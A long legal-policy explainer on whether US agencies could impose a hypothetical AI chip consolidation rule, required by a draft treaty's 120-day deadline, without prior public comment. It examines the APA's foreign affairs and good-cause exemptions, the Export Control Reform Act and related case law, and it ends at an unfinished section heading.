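# Issuing AI Chip Consolidation Rules Without Prior Public Comment: The Foreign Affairs and Good-Cause Exemptions in US Law

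## What rulemaking law requires and why a 120-day treaty deadline is a problem

In the United States, a federal agency that wants to bind private parties with a regulation must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and answer the significant ones before issuing the final text. This procedure, called notice and comment, comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute that also governs how courts review agency actions. Two of the APA's exemptions, for foreign affairs functions and for good cause, would matter if the United States joined an international agreement that required owners of AI chips (the specialized processors that train and run AI systems) to place them in monitored facilities.

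No such agreement is in force, and the talks now proposed are far more modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) discusses a proposed US–China dialogue that followed a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and argues that it should remain an exchange of technical practices and not grow into an arms-control-style deal. A regulation ordering owners to declare and consolidate their chips (a "consolidation rule") is therefore hypothetical. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published draft text for such an agreement in November 2025. The draft gives each country 120 days to finish consolidating chips, which is specific enough to compare with current law.

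### Where the power to make a rule comes from

Rulemaking is how federal agencies develop regulations "to carry out laws passed by Congress", according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Agencies issue an average of more than 2,000 final rules a year. Each rule has the force of law and must be authorized by a statute.

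A treaty does not usually fill that role, because its obligations run between states. Article V of the draft agreement is typical: "Each Party ensures" that large sets of chips within its jurisdiction sit in declared facilities. The party is the United States, so the sentence imposes no duty on a Texas company with a room full of processors. American courts treat many treaties of this kind as "non-self-executing", meaning that they bind the country internationally but create no law for private parties at home until Congress passes an implementing statute. MIRI's drafters expect something similar and point to two precedents. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementation act in 1998 and the Department of Commerce wrote regulations for American firms. After ratification of the Montreal Protocol, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting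 substances.

Existing statutes might give an agency part of the power it needs, but an exemption from the APA gives it none, because an exemption only removes procedural steps. Suppose the Department of Commerce issued a rule requiring a university to ship its cluster to a monitored site, and skipped public comment on the ground that the rule carried out a treaty. If no statute authorized the rule, it would be invalid, however strong the foreign affairs argument was.

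### The steps of section 553

Section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code sets out the APA's rulemaking procedure. Subsection (b) requires the agency to publish a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must describe the public proceedings, cite the legal authority for the rule and give either its terms or the subjects it covers. Since a 2023 amendment, it must also link to a plain-language summary of at most 100 words. An agency may skip publication if everyone subject to the rule is named and either is served personally or has actual notice in some other lawful way. For chip consolidation, this exception might work for a handful of cloud companies, but it would fail for the rest because one purpose of the rule is to find owners whom the government cannot yet name.

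Subsection (c) gives interested persons the chance to submit written data, views or arguments. The agency decides whether to hear anyone in person, and section 553 sets no minimum length for the comment period. The agency must consider the comments it receives and include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Although that phrase suggests a page or two, in practice courts ask whether the agency responded adequately to significant comments, as Leahey notes in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. A rule covering every large AI data center in the country would attract many such comments.

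Subsection (d) requires the agency to publish a substantive rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Rules that relieve a restriction, interpretative rules and policy statements are exempt from this waiting period, but a consolidation rule would be none of these. The agency can also shorten or drop the waiting period "for good cause found and published with the rule". Subsection (e) lets any interested person petition the agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule.

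The Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, adds a further delay. According to GAO, the delay for major rules, the class with the largest economic effects, is 60 days from when Congress receives the rule or when it appears in the Federal Register, whichever is later. A consolidation rule would almost certainly be major.

### What each exemption removes

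The foreign affairs exemption in subsection (a)(1) exempts rulemaking from all of section 553 "to the extent that" it involves a foreign affairs or military function. The good-cause exception in subsection (b)(B) exempts it only from subsection (b), and applies when the agency finds notice and public procedure "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

The foreign affairs exemption applies to all of section 553, so a rule that falls wholly within it is exempt from the requirements for a proposal, comments, a statement of basis and purpose, and a 30-day wait, as well as from the right to petition. The good-cause exemption in (b)(B) applies only to its own subsection, which requires notice. It also removes the comment period, because subsection (c) begins "After notice required by this section", but the 30-day wait remains. An agency that wants its rule to bind immediately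 must make another good-cause finding under subsection (d)(3). The reasons may differ, since a lack of time to take comments does not by itself show that owners need no time to prepare.

| Requirement | Foreign affairs exemption, 553(a)(1) | Good-cause exception, 553(b)(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Published proposal and public comment | Removed | Removed |
| Finding and reasons printed in the rule | Section 553 does not require them | Required |
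| 30-day wait | Removed | Stays, unless the agency makes a finding under 553(d)(3) |
| Right to petition for a change | Removed | Stays |
| 60-day delay for major rules | Stays, unless the agency finds good cause to skip comment | The agency may set an earlier date |
| Judicial review and constitutional claims | Stay | Stay |

The Congressional Review Act's 60-day delay has its own waiver, which requires the same finding as section 553(b)(B), that comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. A drafter who relied on the foreign affairs exemption alone would therefore avoid all of section 553 but could still have to wait 60 days for the rule to take effect.

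The words "to the extent" also limit the foreign affairs exemption. In *Independent Guard Association of Nevada v. O'Leary* (1995), a union challenged a Department of Energy rule, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the military half of the same clause. The court noted that the APA never defines "military function" but reasoned that the wording gives the term "measurable contours". Foreign affairs functions presumably have limits too, and courts differ on whether to set them by the international consequences of public rulemaking or by how directly the rule's subject involves foreign affairs.

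The Ninth Circuit also treated the scope of the military exemption as a question of law, which it decided without deferring to the trial court. An exemption does not keep a rule out of court, partly for this reason and partly because the APA's provisions on judicial review are in a different chapter of title 5, which an exemption from "this section" does not reach. Neither exemption overrides the Constitution. MIRI's drafters suggest that consolidation might rely on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. An owner whose chips the government moved could sue for that compensation whether or not the agency had taken comments.

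Both exemptions are optional. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements in administrative procedure, has urged agencies to use notice and comment wherever appropriate, even in military and foreign affairs matters. It also recommended that Congress narrow the blanket exemption to matters that an executive order requires agencies to keep secret. Other cases would fall under a good-cause standard that mentions the national interest, but Congress has kept the broader wording.

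### The draft agreement and its deadline

MIRI's proposal aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, largely by controlling hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the proposal focuses on hardware because software is hard to monitor, whereas AI chips pass through a few bottlenecks in design and manufacture. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and keep the technical definitions current.

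Article V applies to a "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. One H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the threshold is 15,840 trillion. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they run workloads together over a network. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers equal the threshold, and adding a third in the same building exceeds it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The drafters chose the threshold with training limits in mind, estimating that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the scale of training that the agreement monitors and about two years to reach the scale that it bans.

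Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each country must locate and inventory all its covered clusters and consolidate them into declared facilities. By the same date it must submit a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Splitting a cluster into smaller sets to escape the rule is a violation. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction.

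The burden on an owner would depend mostly on the size of the cluster. A large data center could stay in place under private ownership and accept monitoring. A smaller cluster might have to move into a larger facility and be used remotely by its owner, which the drafters compare to ordinary cloud computing. They expect authorities to find the large sites within days or weeks but concede that consolidation could take longer, because the receiving facilities may need to add capacity.

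The 120-day deadline has stayed the same so far. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the same deadline and definition of a cluster, though it assigned monitoring to a central international agency. MIRI's summary of May 2026 keeps the 16-chip threshold and announces no new deadline. The annotations to the earlier draft describe many of its numbers as best guesses, and negotiators could well choose others. The November 2025 text also includes a staged alternative with shorter deadlines for the biggest operators, giving data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents 10 days and those above 10,000 another 30 days after that.

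### Ordinary rulemaking against the 120-day clock

Estimates of how long a rule takes vary, largely because they start counting at different points. The most recent and weakest estimate comes from frtracker.app's *Regulatory Velocity*, an automated tracker still in beta, which gives a median of 168 days and an average of 206 from proposed to final rule, across 100 rules. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the tracker shows the same ones for the last three months and the last six. They also leave out the time an agency spends writing the proposal. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* (2015–16) counted from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, the government's public list of planned rules, and found a median of 401 days, more than three times the 120-day treaty deadline.

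Both figures cover rules of every size. Economically significant rules, which would include a consolidation rule, took about two and a half years on average, according to an estimate by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen cited in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). That figure is a decade old, but there is little sign that the process has since become several times faster. White House review alone typically takes about two and a half months, as Crews reports in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, and the White House reviews proposed and final rules separately. Two reviews at that pace would take about five months, longer than the 120-day deadline even without time for public comment.

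The agency would have less than 120 days to issue the rule, because the chips must be in place by the deadline and owners need time to comply once the rule binds them. The 60-day delay for major rules would take up half the period. The draft agreement also requires 14 days' notice to the technical body, and the body's approval, before any transfer of chips, so an owner who had to move a cluster by day 120 would need to file the plan by day 106.

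The best counterargument is that the 120 days start at entry into force, and a government knows what it has signed before then. An agency could begin drafting during the negotiations. It could even publish a proposed rule if it had a statute to cite as its legal authority, though for a new treaty it might have to wait for Congress to pass one. The time saved would depend on the gap between signature and entry into force, which could be short in a crisis.

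The time pressure would continue after day 120. The head of the technical body could change the size of a covered cluster immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, on which the United States would sit, approved it. The drafters already mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower threshold. If the American rule had the number 16 written into it, the waiting period before an amendment under section 553 could take effect would alone use up those 30 days.

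## How export-control and sanctions rules take effect at once

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule restricts the supply of AI chips to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It took effect the same day, followed by 60 days for public comment. BIS can act this quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) exempts its export rules from most of the APA. That makes ECRA the closest precedent for a fast rule on AI chips.

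### What the Export Control Reform Act exempts

Section 4821 of title 50, headed *Administrative procedure* in the U.S. Code (2024), exempts the functions exercised under ECRA's export-control part from section 553. It also exempts them from neighboring sections that deal mostly with definitions, hearings, licenses and penalties, and from sections 701 to 706, which let people harmed by an agency's action challenge it in court. ECRA therefore goes further than the foreign affairs exemption, which exempts a rule only from section 553 and leaves it open to an ordinary lawsuit. BIS also does not have to prove anything to use the ECRA exemption, including that public comment would harm foreign relations or that time is short.

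The two exceptions, in sections 4819(c)(2) and 4843(c), require the government to offer a hearing on the record before it fines a company for an export violation or for joining a foreign boycott that US law forbids Americans to support.

As a check, Congress requires the President to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS maintains, and to explain the amendment's intent and rationale. The provision sets no minimum notice period, so notice the day before publication would apparently satisfy it. Under a nearby section of the U.S. Code, Commerce must also send Congress an annual report summarizing the year's regulatory changes.

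Some other procedural laws still apply. The exemption does not list the Congressional Review Act, in sections 801 to 808, so the 60-day delay for major rules may still apply. It also does not list the Paperwork Reduction Act. Under that act, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring an information request that lacks a control number from the White House budget office, and a register of privately owned chips would be an information request. The Regulatory Flexibility Act makes agencies study the effects of their rules on small businesses, but only where some law requires a proposed rule, so an agency that may skip the proposal may skip the study too. BIS used this reasoning in a November 2025 notice in the Federal Register (2025).

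ECRA's exemption copies one in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which excluded the same sections of title 5. But the 1979 act also stated Congress's intent that, where practicable, the government publish proposed export controls for comment before they took effect. Section 4821 contains no such statement. The 1979 act lapsed in 2001, and until 2018 presidents kept export controls in force under emergency powers. During those years BIS usually invoked the APA's foreign affairs exemption, as the agencies in charge of sanctions and arms exports still do.

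### Sanctions and arms exports

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute, lets the President restrict dealings in foreign-owned property after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) turns the President's orders into regulations. IEEPA has no exemption from notice and comment like the one in section 4821, so OFAC needs the foreign affairs exemption to issue rules without it.

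Within a week of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, BIS and OFAC had both issued rules that took effect immediately. BIS, relying on ECRA, made sweeping new controls on exports to Russia effective on the day of the invasion. On March 1, OFAC published its Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations in abbreviated form to give the public immediate guidance, and planned a fuller version for later. OFAC stated that the regulations involved a foreign affairs function, so the APA's requirements for notice, comment and a delayed effective date did not apply.

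The agencies moved at about the same speed, but OFAC's rules were more exposed in court because people affected by sanctions can usually sue under the APA, and some win. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit sided with users of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that OFAC had sanctioned. IEEPA covers property, and the court concluded that software nobody could own, alter or control was not property. A challenger making that kind of ordinary statutory argument under ECRA would face a much harder test.

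The State Department regulates weapons exports under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, mainly through the US Munitions List, which identifies the "defense articles" that need a State Department license. State has claimed the foreign affairs exemption for its weapons export rules since 1954. A 1989 amendment to the act bars judicial review, but only of the designation of items as defense articles.

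| | Export controls | Sanctions | Arms exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | ECRA (2018) | IEEPA (1977) | Arms Export Control Act (1976) |
| Agency that writes the rules | Commerce (BIS) | Treasury (OFAC) | State |
| Usual ground for skipping comment | Section 4821 | Foreign affairs exemption | Foreign affairs exemption |
| Lawsuit under the APA | Closed, with narrow exceptions | Usually open | Closed for decisions about what belongs on the Munitions List |

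### What challengers can still argue

Changji Esquel operates a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. In July 2020 Commerce put the company on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally may not receive American exports, and accused it of using forced labor from Muslim minorities. Changji denied this and sued. Its main argument was about ECRA's text. The provision requiring Commerce to keep a list of dangerous foreign persons refers to a policy on weapons proliferation, terrorism, military threats and critical infrastructure, while human rights appear in a different paragraph.

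In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that section 4821 barred any claim under the APA. Changji could argue only that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. To win, a challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". The judges repeated an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". They also refused to examine whether Commerce had enough evidence of forced labor, because that would have recreated the review that Congress had ruled out.

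Changji lost largely because of a catch-all in section 4813(a)(16), which lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter" unless another law prohibits it. ECRA includes protecting human rights among the purposes of export controls, and nothing in it forbade Commerce to list a company for that reason. The court added that it owed the executive branch deference on foreign affairs and national security. Changji had asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that freezes the agency's action during the case, so the court formally decided only that Changji was unlikely to succeed, but its reading of section 4821 did not depend on the case being at that early stage.

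The standard is just as hard for American companies to meet. Eleven days earlier, the same court had applied it against FedEx, which objected to Commerce's view that a carrier can be liable for shipments it did not know were illegal. Later Supreme Court rulings have changed little. In 2024 the Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but the D.C. Circuit had treated ultra vires review as harder on challengers than that practice. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court itself compared ultra vires claims to a Hail Mary pass and limited them to violations of a specific statutory prohibition.

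The arms-export litigation concerned files for 3D-printed guns. In 2018 the State Department proposed moving non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms up to .50 caliber, along with the related technical data, from the Munitions List to Commerce's control. Both agencies took comments, although State maintained that the foreign affairs exemption made this optional. When the final rules came out in January 2020, 22 states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that gaps in Commerce's controls would let printable gun files spread online.

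The federal district court in Seattle blocked part of State's rule in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2020). The government defended the rule as part of a decade of export reform, during which State had published 26 rules moving less sensitive items off the list. Judge Richard Jones found no evidence in that history that public rulemaking would have had undesirable international consequences, so he refused to apply the foreign affairs exemption. State also cited its own regulation, which classifies the administration of the arms-export statute as a foreign affairs function. Jones held that the regulation did not cover removing items from the list. An agency that relies on its own regulation to prove the exemption should expect the same skepticism.

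A year later, in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction by two votes to one. The majority held that the bar on reviewing a "designation" covers removals from the Munitions List as well as additions, and that ECRA protected Commerce's rule even more completely. The federal government can be sued only with its consent. The APA gives that consent for most challenges to agency action, but ECRA withdraws it here. The majority called the effect of section 4821 "judicially unreviewable". That goes further than the D.C. Circuit's later position, although the states had not brought an ultra vires claim.

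State won in the Ninth Circuit because Congress had barred review by statute, and the court did not decide whether the foreign affairs exemption applied. In a footnote, the court suggested that it may have applied, reasoning that Congress accepted State's position when it passed the 1976 act and left the existing regulations in force. Jones's ruling on the exemption is therefore not binding, but other judges can still find his demand for evidence persuasive.

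Even a lawsuit that fails can delay a rule past a treaty deadline. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2021), the injunction dated from March 6, 2020, and the Ninth Circuit vacated it on April 27, 2021. The states had blocked part of the rule for almost 14 months, about three and a half times the 120 days in MIRI's draft agreement.

### Fast rules on AI since 2025

On January 15, 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, an interim final rule that required a license to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and smaller orders. The rule was already in effect when it was published, but BIS gave companies 120 days, until May 15, to comply with most of it. In May, under a new administration, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations until the remote-access rule removed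 it in November 2026.

The Affiliates Rule followed on September 30, 2025. It automatically extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties, directly or through other firms. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) explains that BIS suspended the rule for a year on November 10 as part of a trade deal with China. The restrictions were to return automatically on November 10, 2026, but BIS extended the suspension until January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

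All of this happened without prior public comment. BIS cited ECRA for both the suspension and its extension, and each time used the same sentence to explain that it had not considered the comments on the original rule. It said it would consider them in "future, subsequent rulemakings". More than a year after inviting comments on the Affiliates Rule, BIS had changed the rule's status twice and still not answered them. An interim final rule lets the public comment, but ECRA sets no deadline for BIS to respond and does not allow an ordinary lawsuit if it never does.

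In June 2026 Commerce controlled two AI models without issuing a rule. It used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for transactions that the regulations would otherwise allow. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and sent it to the AI developer Anthropic on June 12, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). Reuters reported on it on June 15. The letter required a license before the company exported, reexported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models, or gave any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

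Anthropic took the models down. A second letter allowed it to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign staff, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement entirely, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The episode lasted 18 days, less than the 30-day wait that section 553 normally requires before a new rule takes effect.

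Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had also gone out without interagency review, which he said the law did not require (S&P Global, 2026). The letter did not amend any regulation, so ECRA's duty to notify two committees in advance did not, on its face, apply.

The letter's legal basis is open to question. It cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), on interim controls for emerging and foundational technologies, and a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Unlike most of ECRA, section 4817 calls for notice and comment when the government identifies emerging or foundational technologies. A challenger could ask whether the government had identified these models as either. Tech Policy Press, in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions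 Remain*, notes a more basic dispute over whether existing powers cover access to an AI model at all. The withdrawal came before any court had to decide these questions.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 comes closer than any of these to regulating how owners use chips they already have. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet is not an export. The new rule narrows that position by controlling the chips behind the service. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. If an overseas data center starts such a service after receiving the chips, its owner or operator may need the license. Owners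 and operators already providing the service have 90 days to get one.

BIS considers a volume significant if it exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,840, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, almost 50 times the 16-chip threshold in MIRI's draft. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes some of the rule's changes as unanticipated and as having major implications for a broad set of industries. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

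### Could a consolidation rule use the same authority?

ECRA authorizes Commerce to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export leaves the United States, and a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. ECRA defines an in-country transfer as a change in the use or user of an item within the same foreign country. A university in Ohio that keeps 24 H100s in its own building does none of these things. MIRI's draft would nonetheless require the United States to make that university declare its chips and perhaps move them.

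A government lawyer could still argue that ECRA authorizes rules on domestic chip storage. One of the act's stated purposes is to help the United States fulfill its declared international obligations, and a chip treaty would create some. Section 4813(a)(16) also allows any other action necessary to carry out the act. The lawyer could say that Commerce must know where chips are to enforce its export controls, because chips in unknown locations are easier to smuggle. If an owner sued, the government would answer that ECRA does not prohibit rules on domestic storage, and that *Changji Esquel* requires a challenger to point to a clear prohibition. A rule with weak statutory support might therefore survive because ECRA makes that weakness so hard to challenge in court.

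ECRA would still be a weak legal basis for a chip consolidation order. Changji Esquel and Commerce disagreed about the reasons for which Commerce could restrict exports to a foreign company, but neither disputed that exports were involved. An order to move processors from one Ohio building to another would restrict no export. ECRA's catch-all covers only what is necessary "to carry out this subchapter", and the APA exemption covers only functions exercised "under this subchapter", so a judge who thought the order fell outside ECRA would have reason to reject both Commerce's authority to issue it and its exemption from the APA. The D.C. Circuit left room for challenges to errors so extreme that they are "jurisdictional or nearly so". Owners could also make arguments that Changji Esquel did not raise in its request for an injunction, above all a claim for compensation under the Takings Clause.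 A company that refused to comply could contest the rule's validity when the government tried to fine it.

The smuggling argument supports a reporting duty better than it supports consolidation. Commerce could plausibly require a company to keep records on chips that it might later export, or to disclose where they are. Commerce would find it much harder to explain why preventing smuggling requires a university to give up physical possession of a cluster it has no plans to sell.

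Some parts of export law apply inside the United States. ECRA lets Commerce regulate the activities of Americans "wherever located", but only in connection with a short list of dangers, such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services. Training an AI model for an American customer is not on the list. Commerce also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export. That rule can have large domestic effects, as Anthropic's withdrawal of its models showed, but it concerns the transfer of knowledge and code and does not let Commerce decide which building houses a processor.

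IEEPA has a different gap. It lets the President regulate even the holding and use of property inside the United States, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in it. A foreign company's data center in Virginia might be covered, while an identical one that is wholly American-owned would not be. A treaty that required every covered cluster to be in a declared facility would have to apply to both.

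"Is informed" letters would not close the gap either. They take effect faster than any rule, and a few dozen of them would reach the largest cloud companies. But a letter can impose only license requirements that ECRA authorizes, and the government cannot send one to an owner it cannot yet identify.

Under ECRA, Commerce could refuse to license exports of AI chips to any foreign site that was not a declared facility, and could make monitoring a condition of each license. It could also extend the remote-access rule's approach to overseas owners who later moved their chips or changed how they used them. These measures would help implement the treaty abroad and could take effect on the day of publication.

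To impose duties on owners of chips already in the United States, Commerce would need power from an implementing statute, and it would be wise to put those duties in a separate rule. In the 3D-printed gun case, the Ninth Circuit matched each agency's rule to the statute behind it and would not let the states reach Commerce's rule by attacking the State Department's. By the same logic, Commerce could not shield an order to an Ohio university from the APA by printing it in the same document as an export control, because section 4821 covers functions exercised under ECRA and the order would rest on another law. Unless that law contained its own exemption, the domestic rule would have to satisfy section 553 or qualify for one of the APA's exceptions, and chip owners could challenge it under the APA.

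## Writing the exemption into the implementing statute

Congress could set the procedure for a consolidation rule in the same act that authorizes it. It could exempt the rule from the APA outright, as it did for export controls in section 4821. It could also order the agency to issue an interim final rule by a set date and take comments afterward, or keep the ordinary procedure but shorten the comment period. If the act set a deadline without specifying a procedure, the courts would have to decide whether the APA still applied.

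### What counts as an express exemption

Under section 559 of title 5, courts may not hold that a later statute supersedes or modifies the APA "except to the extent that it does so expressly". This limit applies to both the rulemaking procedure in section 553 and the judicial review provisions in chapter 7.

Courts apply section 559 less strictly than its literal text, which would require Congress to name the APA whenever it wanted to depart from it. In *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955), the Supreme Court relied on the language and legislative history of a 1952 immigration statute to hold that it had displaced the APA's hearing requirements, but warned that such exemptions are "not lightly to be presumed". Courts are flexible partly because no Congress can bind a later one, which stays free to repeal or amend section 559 itself. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice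 and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) cites *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), in which the Supreme Court read a similar clause in another law as "a less demanding interpretive requirement" for this reason.

The D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal rules, asks whether Congress has set up procedures "so clearly different from those required by the APA" that it must have meant to replace them. Congress can meet that test without mentioning the APA by telling the agency to follow some other procedure, but usually not by setting a deadline.

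### Why a deadline alone is risky

The Clean Air Act amendments of August 1977 gave states 120 days to list which of their regions met national air quality standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then had 60 days to publish the lists with any changes it thought necessary. Congress did not mention notice and comment. EPA published its list in March 1978, a month late. It had not issued a proposal first, and it made the list effective immediately, saying the schedule left no time for comment.

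New Jersey, which wanted EPA to list more regions as failing the ozone standard, challenged the rule and won in the D.C. Circuit's *State of New Jersey v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1980). The court reasoned that EPA could have published the states' own lists as a proposal and taken comments on them. EPA had invited comments for 60 days after issuing the rule, but the court held that this did not make up for failing to take comments beforehand, because an agency is less likely to consider alternatives seriously once its rule is in force.

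Other appeals courts had divided over the same EPA rule. The Third and Fifth Circuits ruled against the agency. The Third Circuit thought Congress must have known the schedule was tight, and took its silence as a sign that the APA still applied. The Sixth and Seventh Circuits upheld the rule. The Seventh Circuit calculated that public comment would have added at least five months and left the states less than six months to write their pollution plans. The Supreme Court declined to review the Seventh Circuit's decision in January 1980. Justice Rehnquist dissented, warning that people in different parts of the country would have different procedural protections whenever a deadline was close.

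Some deadlines are short enough to rule out comment by themselves. The D.C. Circuit distinguished a 1978 case in which an energy agency had only 15 days to issue regulations. MIRI's 120-day deadline falls between that and the 180 days Congress gave the states and EPA together. If Congress wrote only the treaty deadline into law, an owner could argue that Commerce had seen the treaty text months earlier and could have proposed a rule then. A court that followed *New Jersey* might well agree.

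### Ordering an interim final rule

Congress took more care in April 1983, when it replaced Medicare's system for paying hospitals. It required the Secretary of Health and Human Services to publish interim payment rates by September 1, which left 134 days to write the interim rules. The rates would take effect on October 1 "without the necessity for consideration of comments received", and the Secretary had until December 31 to affirm or change them after considering the comments. The interim rules filled 133 pages of the Federal Register.

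Eight Sacramento hospitals later sued because an error in wage data had cost them $730,600 and the department would not correct past payments. They argued, among other things, that the department had adopted this policy without proper notice and comment. Judge Rogers (1994), in *Methodist Hospital of Sacramento v. Shalala*, rejected the argument, holding that the special procedure and the strict deadlines together gave the Secretary good cause to skip prior comment.

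Four years later, the same court upheld an interim rule based on the statute alone. In October 1996 Congress had directed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to charge aircraft that cross US airspace without taking off or landing in the country, and to publish the fees "as an interim final rule, pursuant to which public comment will be sought". Congress set no deadline for the interim rule and did not mention the APA. The FAA published the fees in March 1997 and began charging them in May. It had not properly claimed good cause, so its procedural defense depended entirely on the statute.

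Judge Sentelle found that sufficient in *Asiana Airlines v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1998). He reasoned that the special procedure would have had no effect if the FAA had to propose the fees and take comments before issuing an interim final rule. He added that strict deadlines "standing alone" do not amount to good cause or expressly modify the APA.

The airlines also claimed that aviation agreements with Canada and other countries entitled them to consultation before charges changed. The court found that most of these agreements stated general aims. The Canadian agreement required governments only to "encourage" consultation, and the FAA had in any case held meetings and accepted 40 comments before the fees began. A chip treaty that guaranteed consultation with owners could strengthen this argument for challengers, so the treaty's negotiators and the statute's drafters should compare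 texts.

The court accepted the FAA's procedure but vacated the rule, because Congress had required the fees to be "directly related" to the cost of the service and the FAA had divided its fixed costs partly by how sensitive different users were to price. The FAA refunded about $40 million. A consolidation rule would be harder to undo, because owners might already have moved their chips or shut down their server rooms by the time a court ruled. An order from Congress to issue an interim rule protects only the procedure, so Congress would still need to state clearly which chips the agency may move and on what terms.

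### A full exemption or a shorter comment period

A full exemption would give owners the fewest grounds to challenge the rule. If Congress copied section 4821, Commerce could issue and amend the rule as freely as it now changes export controls. This would matter most after an urgent change to the treaty's chip threshold, when Commerce would need to amend its rule almost as quickly as the treaty changed.

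The argument against a full exemption is that consolidation would be far more intrusive than most export controls. A company that cannot sell a chip abroad still has the chip, but an owner under a consolidation rule might have to hand it over. That owner would have no right to comment before or after the rule took effect, and little chance to contest it in court. Congress could adopt only part of the export-control model, exempting the rule from section 553 but keeping judicial review. This would save nearly as much time, because section 553 causes the delay before a rule is issued.

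Shortening the comment period would save less time than it seems to, because an agency can already choose a two-week period and risk a court challenge. Much of the remaining delay comes after the final rule, from the APA's 30-day wait and the Congressional Review Act's 60-day delay for major rules. An agency that takes comments first may also lose the ability to waive the 60-day delay for good cause. GAO concluded that the Health Care Financing Administration could not claim good cause to waive the delay for a rule it had proposed in 1996, because it had used notice and comment.

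Suppose Commerce published a proposal on the day the treaty entered into force, took comments for 15 days and needed another 15 to answer them. The final rule would be ready on day 30 but could not take effect until day 90, and owners would have 30 days to comply. A statute that shortened the comment period would therefore have to remove both waiting periods too. A short comment period would then be attractive, because Commerce could learn of problems before the rule took effect, such as a receiving facility that lacked the power supply for the chips it was due to take.

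### How the Energy Department misused a shortcut

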